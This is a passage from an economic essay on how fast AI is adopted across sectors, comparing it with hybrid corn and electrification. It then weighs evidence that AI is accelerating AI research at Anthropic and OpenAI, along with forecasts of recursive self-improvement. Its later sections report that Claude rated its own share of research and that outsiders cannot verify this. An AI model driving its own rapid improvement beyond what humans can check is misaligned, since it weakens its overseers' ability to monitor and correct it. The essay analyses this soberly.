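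Farmers in the South started late mostly because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than ten years after those for the Midwest.

Farmers adopted the new seed faster where it added more profit. It raised yields by about 15 to 20% everywhere, which meant 9 to 12 more bushels an acre on land that yielded 60, but only 2 or 3 more on land that yielded 15. A large gain is also easier to notice. Farmers doubted the seed at first and tried it on a small part of their land, much as a programmer might try an AI agent on a single task.

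The study suggests that a sector can start using a technology late and still adopt it quickly. AI companies concentrated on coding early, partly because programmers would pay for it, just as seed companies started in the Midwest. Anthropic didn't release Cowork until early 2026, so accountants' low use of agents in 2025 is weak evidence of how fast they can change.

Griliches's curve also shows how hard it is to compare speeds while a technology is still spreading. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, the share of computing workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 55% in February 2025 to 78% in May 2026, while the share among all workers rose from 33% to 45%. The table converts these figures into speeds under different assumptions about the ceiling.

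| Group | Assumed ceiling | Speed (b) | Years to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing workers | 100% | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| All workers | 100% | 0.41 | 9.8 |
| All workers | 60% | 0.72 | 5.5 |

If every worker will eventually use AI, computing workers have been adopting it twice as fast as the rest. If only 60% ever will, because many jobs are mostly physical, the average worker has been adopting it almost as fast as computing workers. Nobody knows yet what share of workers will eventually use AI, and the figures for computing come from small samples, so the data fit both possibilities. The data also show only whether people use AI at all.

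Profitability may not fully explain even the spread of hybrid corn. Griliches tried and failed to explain the differences between states with measures of living standards, but he admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land were found in the same places, which made their effects hard to separate. Software has the same problem, since programmers are skilled with computers, have checkable output and face few rules. The effects are even harder to separate there because software is only one sector, while Griliches could compare hundreds of areas.

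### Electric power, slow nationally and fast locally

Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow diffusion. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the delay in American factories mainly to the cost of scrapping equipment that still worked. In factories built around steam or water power, shafts and belts drove the machines. Many owners attached electric motors to the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came only with the redesigned factories that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which needed a separate motor for each machine and usually a new, single-storey building.

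Power also became much cheaper from about 1914, and firms invested heavily in new plants during the 1920s. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) rose 76% in manufacturing over the decade, compared with about 22% in the private economy as a whole.

Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. David and Wright describe this pattern with a comparison from the economist Arnold Harberger, who distinguished growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, from growth like mushrooms, which pop up here and there. The 1920s gains were the yeast kind. They are good evidence for the uniform version, because obstacles common to most factories seem to have held them all back and then eased at about the same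 time.

The exception was transport equipment, which includes cars. Its productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade, when Ford introduced the moving assembly line. An observer in 1919 could have seen one industry far ahead and concluded it was a special case, just before most of the others sped up. David and Wright also stress that wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave every manufacturer a reason to save labour, so electricity was not the only cause.

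Other historians have found much less delay in particular uses. In *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, Goldfarb (2005) studied urban transport, printing and paper making between 1880 and 1930, comparing adoption before and after a workable electric solution to each industry's problems first appeared. The long delays came before that point, and adoption was generally rapid afterwards. This contradicts the common explanation that users needed a long time to hear about electric motors and adapt to them.

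Location also affected when factories got cheap power. Early power stations could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had it years before those elsewhere. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used this difference to measure electricity's effect on manufacturing in large American cities from 1890 to 1940. Industries that used a lot of energy should have gained most from electricity, but only where it was available. They therefore measured the productivity gap between energy-intensive and other industries within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and compared it with the gap farther away.

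Energy-intensive industries near hydropower plants were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, the productivity of industries that used a lot of energy, relative to those that used little, had grown about 10% more near hydropower than elsewhere. Factories near the plants also reorganised within about ten years, with more machinery per worker and a wider variety of jobs. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the familiar long delay reappeared. The same records therefore show slow diffusion nationally and fast diffusion wherever cheap power had arrived.

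That is a serious problem for the uniform version, because reorganising factories was supposed to take decades. But "fast" here only means faster than that. The researchers worked mostly from censuses taken every ten years, so they could not have seen a change within two years. A reorganisation that takes a decade would still be too slow for anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030.

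### Did early industries predict the later ones?

The industries that adopted electricity and computers first mostly stayed ahead, but their speed was a poor predictor of how long the others would take. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, ranked industries by how much they used each technology at different dates. They calculated the rank correlation between dates, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and about 0 if the later order is unrelated to the earlier one.

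The correlation between 1889 and 1929 was 0.64 for electricity in 15 manufacturing industries. The correlation between 1961 and 2001 was 0.56 for information technology (IT) in 62 sectors, measured as IT's share of each sector's equipment and buildings. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the order as even more stable for IT than for electricity. That is doubtful over periods this long, but in both cases the early leaders were more likely than not to stay near the top.

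If every industry follows the same adoption curve, their order stays the same whether the second starts one year after the first or thirty. The delays differed between electricity and IT. Manufacturing industries took up electricity at roughly the same time. With IT, six sectors had passed 5% by 1975, while others did not adopt it substantially until after 1985. Someone who looked only at the leading sectors in 1975 could not have known that the rest would take so long. With electricity, they might have greatly overestimated the delay if they had looked only at the leading factories in 1900.

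Programmers' rapid adoption of agents is weak evidence about when accountants will follow. The order in which other occupations will adopt them is somewhat easier to guess, since scientists and business staff already use AI during a larger share of their work hours than most people do.

### Why the economy-wide figure settles so little

A small sector can change completely without much effect on the economy-wide average. Suppose a sector employs 3% of all workers, and the share of them using a technology rises from zero to 90%. That raises use across the whole economy by only 2.7 percentage points (3% × 90). If 20% of all other workers use the technology throughout, the total goes from 19.4% to 22.1%, which looks like slow diffusion.

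Computing workers hold about 4% of American jobs. Between February 2025 and May 2026, their use of AI rose by 23 points, while use among all workers rose by 12. Computing workers account for about 0.9 of those 12 points, so most of the increase happened outside computing, and fast adoption in software can't explain it.

A slow rise in total use can hide a series of fast changes. In an economy of ten equal sectors, for example, total use would rise by three percentage points a year if all ten sectors rose together at that rate. It would rise just as slowly if each sector went from no use to 90% in three years, starting when the one before it had finished.

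| Year | Sectors change one after another | Sectors change together | Economy-wide use in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One at 90%, nine at zero | All at 9% | 9% |
| 15 | Five at 90%, five at zero | All at 45% | 45% |
| 30 | All at 90% | All at 90% | 90% |

Economy-wide use takes 30 years to reach 90% in both scenarios, so both look slow to anyone who sees only the total. But in the first scenario no sector needs more than three years once it begins, which matters a great deal to workers whose sector is next.

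Bick and colleagues found that occupations' rates of AI use are spread fairly evenly between about 10% and 80%. That doesn't look like occupations changing one after another, which would leave most near zero or near their ceiling, or changing together, which would leave most near the average. Overlapping adoption curves with different starts and speeds would produce an even spread, but so would different ceilings, since an animal caretaker has fewer uses for a chatbot than a lawyer does.

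### If not even in software, then where?

In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use software as evidence that most other jobs are relatively safe. They argue that because software has had no mass layoffs despite light regulation, most other professions are likely to be "even more cushioned".

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about layoffs with company examples and state data. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Since March 2025, companies announcing mass layoffs in New York State have been able to tick a box for automation. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers.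 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting.

But layoffs are a poor measure of lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that firms tend to respond to AI by hiring more slowly, because staff turnover shrinks a workforce without the cost of dismissals. Crane and Soto found a slowdown in coding jobs, which Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 3 percentage points a year compared with growth without AI. They think the true effect is smaller, since the study leaves out people who started working for themselves. But if the gap were real and lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer coding jobs than otherwise, possibly without any mass layoffs.

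The argument also relies on the unstated premise that software's barriers are the lowest, so whatever protects programmers protects other workers at least as well. That is plausible for regulation, although most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry, and one who works for a hospital or a bank may face many of its rules. But light regulation can't be what has protected programmers' jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute that protection to the need for people to decide what to build and answer for the result, and to demand, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper.

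Demand can make the difference between more jobs and fewer. Suppose AI raises output per worker by a fraction g, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. Then:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 + g)^(ε − 1)

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. In the last column, regulation lets workers use AI only for a few tasks.

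| Elasticity of demand | Output per worker rises 50% | Output per worker rises 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% more jobs | 5% more jobs |
| 0.5 | 18% fewer jobs | 5% fewer jobs |

Regulation reduces the change in both rows, but it does not determine whether jobs grow or shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. They believe demand for software is far from its limit. If they are right, programmers are unusually well protected against job losses, and a profession with stronger regulation but limited demand could still lose more jobs than programming.

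The 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions that copywriters and translators had seen substantial job losses. Neither occupation generally requires a licence, and a client who wants a leaflet translated may not need anyone to make difficult decisions. These cases don't refute the later claim, which is about "most" professions, but they show that some jobs have less protection than those in software. Software has not fully tested that protection either, because so little of the extra code has become finished products.

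### The critics' case

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the speed of AI's spread, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay takes its evidence from the most conservative ones, such as hospitals and courts. His argument appears in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast.

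Alexander's explanation is that people can use a general chatbot without an institution's approval. A hospital that wants a tool for predicting sepsis has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing, as Alexander says he and many colleagues do. He cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

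He is right that people often adopt AI before their institutions do, and this weakens any version of the slow-diffusion view that relies mainly on regulation. Financial advisers use AI about as widely as programmers. But the 76% figure is hard to believe for doctors in general. Even in early 2026, only 17% of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey used AI to help with diagnosis.

Consulting AI is also very different from letting it run something. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website thought it mattered more how long AI agents take to control real processes once suitable agents exist. The commenter mentioned still having to sign documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using email. By this standard software is well ahead, because agents write, test and sometimes merge code, while most of the use Alexander describes in medicine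 and law is consultation.

Whether the boldest adopters set the pace also depends on competition. A software company that works twice as fast can take customers from a slower one, but a law firm that does the same still has to wait for the judge. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, which use AI for their own research and face few barriers. It expects the decisive adoption to happen there.

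Slow adoption by institutions would also not prove that AI is an ordinary technology, because a hospital's committees might take just as long to approve an extraordinary one.

### Can anything count against the barrier version?

A supporter of the barrier version can say that a sector's barriers were low if it adopted AI quickly and high if it adopted AI slowly. But someone who judges the barriers only after seeing the speed of adoption can explain any outcome this way, so the explanation predicts nothing.

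Griliches nearly made the same mistake. He concluded that farmers and seed producers had on the whole behaved as if they were maximising profit, and he predicted that wherever the evidence seemed to show otherwise, a closer look would find the change had been less profitable than it appeared. On its own, that prediction would protect his theory from any counterexample. But the theory is testable because Griliches measured profitability separately from adoption, using corn yields and the acreage of corn per farm. If farmers with high yields had switched slowly, his explanation would have failed.

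Supporters of the barrier version could do the same for AI by rating occupations on how long it takes to check the output, how much harm a mistake does, who is liable for it, and how easily a worker can try an agent. They could then see whether the ratings predict which occupations adopt agents next. Published measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI aren't suitable for this, because most of them describe which tasks AI could perform and not the barriers to using it.

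The 2025 essay does make one prediction that could prove wrong, which is that diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks. The prediction would fail if most hospitals let AI make diagnoses without a doctor's review by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make such predictions, but they gave no probabilities and described the essay as stating a worldview "rather than defending a proposition". Readers therefore have to judge for themselves how much the evidence from any one sector should change their minds.

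### A forecast made before the event

In February 2025, when coding agents had barely begun to spread, the labour economist David Autor made a prediction that was easier to check. He said that AI would deeply affect software developers' jobs and that "it will happen faster for their occupation than for others". The New York Times quoted him in an article that The Star reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is prompting an evolution, not extinction, for coders* (2025).

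The forecast has held up well so far. It was not especially daring, since the article already described developers as among the first to adopt AI. But Bick and colleagues' early figures for general AI use showed little sign that computing workers were far ahead, and their lead over the average grew mostly in the six months after Autor spoke.

Unlike Autor, Narayanan and Kapoor explained AI's fast spread in software engineering after it had happened. Two months after Autor's forecast, they called AI's effect on real software engineering modest. In June 2026, when adoption was plainly very fast, they noted that the profession had few regulatory barriers. Their explanation may still be correct, but it deserves less credit than a forecast because nobody can know whether they would have picked software engineering in advance.

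Autor should not get too much credit either. He gave no date or size for the effect, and the quotation is about developers' jobs, not their use of tools. Many people were making forecasts at the time, and some were bound to be right. The same Star article also reports Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would match a mid-level engineer during 2025.

The next sectors offer a fairer test because the outcome is still unknown. Business and financial staff are a good test case. If the share of their work hours that AI assists keeps growing at its pace since late 2024, it will reach computing's present 15% in early 2029. The table sets out what each position implies. No supporter of any position has given dates, so these are inferences from their arguments.

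| Group | Uniform version | Barrier version | Alexander's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial staff | Growth slows, and AI assists 15% of hours only in the 2030s | Growth speeds up where agents become easy to start and their output is easy to check | Growth speeds up almost everywhere, led by the keenest users |
| Lawyers and doctors | All uses grow slowly | Research and drafting grow quickly, but AI's work still gets a professional's review | Use grows about as fast as in unlicensed office work, including for important decisions |
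| Translators and copywriters | Adoption is no faster than elsewhere | Adoption is fast, since there are few rules and most mistakes are cheap | Adoption is fast |

Data on translators and copywriters can't distinguish the barrier version from Alexander's argument, because both imply fast adoption in those jobs. Data on lawyers and doctors can, if surveys ask how often they act on AI's work without checking it. The existing surveys mostly ask whether they use AI at all.

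## Could fast adoption in software speed up everything else?

Fast adoption in software could speed up other sectors, probably more through better AI than through cheaper code. Cheap code lets firms automate small office tasks, but it doesn't give them access to data, permission to change a process, or knowledge of how their staff do the work. AI companies use coding agents to develop their next models, and an outside review estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Researchers disagree about how far this acceleration can go and how much even far better AI would change a hospital or a court.

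### Tasks that were never worth a programmer's time

Most offices have small jobs that a program could do, such as copying orders from emails into a spreadsheet. Few firms would hire a programmer to automate one, because the program would cost more than it saved. AI makes the code cheaper, but the firm still has to pay someone to find out how the staff do the job, connect the program to the firm's records, get it approved and train people to use it.

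Suppose a firm wants a new program to pay for itself within two years, and staff time costs $40 an hour over 50 working weeks a year. If the program takes over a job completely, it is worth building when the job takes at least this long:

hours a week = (cost of code + other costs) ÷ (2 × 50 × $40)

The table applies the formula to two workplaces with invented costs.

| Cost of the code | Small office, other costs of $8,000 | Hospital department, other costs of $60,000 |
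|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 9.5 hours a week | 22.5 hours a week |
| $3,000 | 2.75 hours a week | 15.75 hours a week |
| Nothing | 2 hours a week | 15 hours a week |

A 90% fall in the price of code cuts the minimum by 71% in the office, but by only 30% in the hospital. Making the code free after that changes little in either workplace. Cheap code could therefore widen the gap between workplaces where change is easy and those where it is hard.

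### Coding agents for people who don't code

With an agent, the office may not need a programmer. Someone who wants to know which customers the firm billed twice can ask the agent for a list. The agent writes a short program, runs it on the invoices, checks the totals and returns the list. The user doesn't have to read the code. This is why a tool built for programmers, such as Codex, can also do office work.

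Non-programmers succeed with coding agents nearly as often as software engineers do, but so far few non-programmers outside the companies that make the agents use them. There is little evidence yet that agents have made these users more productive. The sharp rise in token use among OpenAI's legal staff doesn't show that they finished contracts sooner, and a successful session may have produced a tool that nobody used again. The usual counts of apps and releases also exclude small internal programs. It is plausible that easier coding is already making other sectors more productive, but the argument for this is currently based more on reasoning than on measurement.

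### What cheap code leaves out

An agent can't always reach the data it needs. A firm's records may sit in a supplier's system that accepts no outside connections, or contain personal details that the firm isn't allowed to share with an AI company. Writing code to convert the files to another format doesn't give anyone the right to open them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such restrictions slow learning across a whole sector, because developers can't easily use what happens in one hospital to improve a product for another.

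Permission is a separate problem, and institutions can withhold it for a long time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of not modernising it are obvious. Cheaper code would not remove the obstacles to reform. They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already captured much of the gain available there. The actual bottlenecks tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints.

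The third missing ingredient is knowledge of the workflow, much of which nobody has written down. An experienced clerk knows which customer always pays late and which manager has to see an unusual order. AI companies have begun to send engineers to learn this in person. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. This approach can work well, but it spreads far more slowly than a software update because each engineer can learn only a few businesses at a time.

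Better AI might learn the workflow itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and on this point he is close to the slow-diffusion view. But he also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI could soon take over the research that would remove these weaknesses.

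### Why a few companies might be enough

AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so a tool that helps programmers also helps the people who build the tool. This is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, summarised the argument in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He said that AI companies would gradually hand their research over to AI until it did all of it. Progress would then accelerate, probably a lot. Current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly, leaving AI that could learn from experience as flexibly as an expert.

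Only a handful of companies have to adopt AI quickly for this to happen. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a diagnostic tool does not delay the next model, because the AI company doesn't need the hospital's approval to train it. Slow customers could still delay new models indirectly, since sales help pay for computing power. But as long as investors cover the shortfall, AI could keep improving while most of the economy barely used it.

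Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points to AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours in 2026. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions, but replies that AI companies need such questions less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Trying thousands of modest ideas would therefore be much more valuable in AI than in mathematics.

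Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them already knew about attention, a technique that helps a model connect distant parts of a text and makes training easier to divide among many chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could find similar improvements that people have missed.

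The comparison has a weakness, however, because testing an idea about training usually requires training a model, which takes far more computing power and time than checking a proof by computer. A method that helps a small model also may not help a large one.

### What the AI companies report

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This system would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of AI use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

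Those measures had grown fast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. According to Patel, the top 10% of users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 21 working days, that comes to nearly 100 times the $1,500 a month that Uber allows each employee for a coding tool. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs may be lower, but few other programmers can afford to use AI as its researchers do.

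The agents are heavily used and can do some jobs that take days, but they aren't reliable. OpenAI described their uneven performance in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a trained model.

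Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a different measure, the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, grouped them, and rated each group on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

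Claude itself produced the ratings, and outsiders would find it hard to spot a wrong judgement about who led a task. The 26% doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true gain is probably larger, but its size depends on how much time that help saves.

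### How much faster is AI improving?

The best measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

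The result is less certain than the interval suggests, because it also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change.

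Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the result convincing but concedes that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's model Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

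Still, the estimate is higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic said in its stock offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

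The index is a limited guide to other sectors, mainly because most of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on. A model could improve twice as fast at those tasks without getting any faster at learning how an accounts department works.

### Computing power as the brake

Faster researchers can't speed up AI by the same amount, because they still have to wait for experiments. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much faster the researchers must have become. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power. If growth in training power stays the same, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that software improves through a combination of labour and computing power for experiments, and that both matter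 equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments doesn't increase, doubling the pace takes four times the labour. The table shows what Cotra's assumptions imply, and its last column covers the case in which computing power rises in step with labour.

| Share of earlier progress due to training power | Software must improve | Labour needed, same power for experiments | Labour needed, power rises with labour |
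|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Half | 3 times as fast | 9 times | 3 times |

After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so the staff's impressions are weak support. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, based on the amount of code merged in the spring, was only about 2.5 times, though it covered earlier models.

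The last column of the table suggests a way to reconcile these numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so if both grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

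AI is arguably responsible for some of the extra computing power too, since companies would have less reason to buy it without more ideas to test. But a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, while adding computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity. If the acceleration depends on both, it can't continue for long at the speed of software alone. Cotra's formula may be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of computing power. If the two were as hard to substitute for each other as code and human work are in the bottleneck formula, faster researchers alone could never double the pace.

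METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

### Would better AI overcome the other barriers?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, not to reach a sudden moment when it takes over. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, learning whether a drug is safe takes trials on people, and society will not allow ten times as many because the AI that designed the drug has improved.

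This argument is convincing about permission but less so about knowledge. Improving a model does not give it the right to sign a prescription. However, an AI that learned as well as a new employee could pick up a firm's unwritten rules by working there, and its copies could do the same in other firms at the same time. If missing unwritten knowledge is a large part of why adoption is slow, better AI would remove a barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as mostly external. Better AI might also lead institutions to grant permission sooner, though, judging by air traffic control, obvious benefits are not always enough.

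In the 2025 guide, they also wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design. That claim looks doubtful after METR's assessment, even though people still direct the research. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was "more likely" if self-improvement was achieved. They did not explain how such an AI would get past the external limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the thesis they would give up.

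### The forecasts in late 2026

During the autumn, Patel came to expect faster AI progress. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of this change came from watching AI's progress in mathematics, so it is justified only to the extent that progress on proofs predicts progress on experiments.

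Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a more cautious forecast in the debate with Kokotajlo. Both estimated the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and makes about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance within three years, because he saw too little evidence that the process would continue for that long. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

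METR's result doesn't settle this disagreement. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period, so we can't tell from its experience what AI would achieve with a fixed amount. A better test would be a company whose models kept improving faster while its computing power for experiments stayed level, but no AI company is likely to run that test voluntarily.

Erdil still expects AI to keep advancing. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 14 years away. This could be the date when AI is able to do every job, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still expect decades more before most workplaces used AI that way. But if it is the date when AI is actually doing every job, then even the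 cautious side of this debate expects much faster change than is consistent with the slow-diffusion view.
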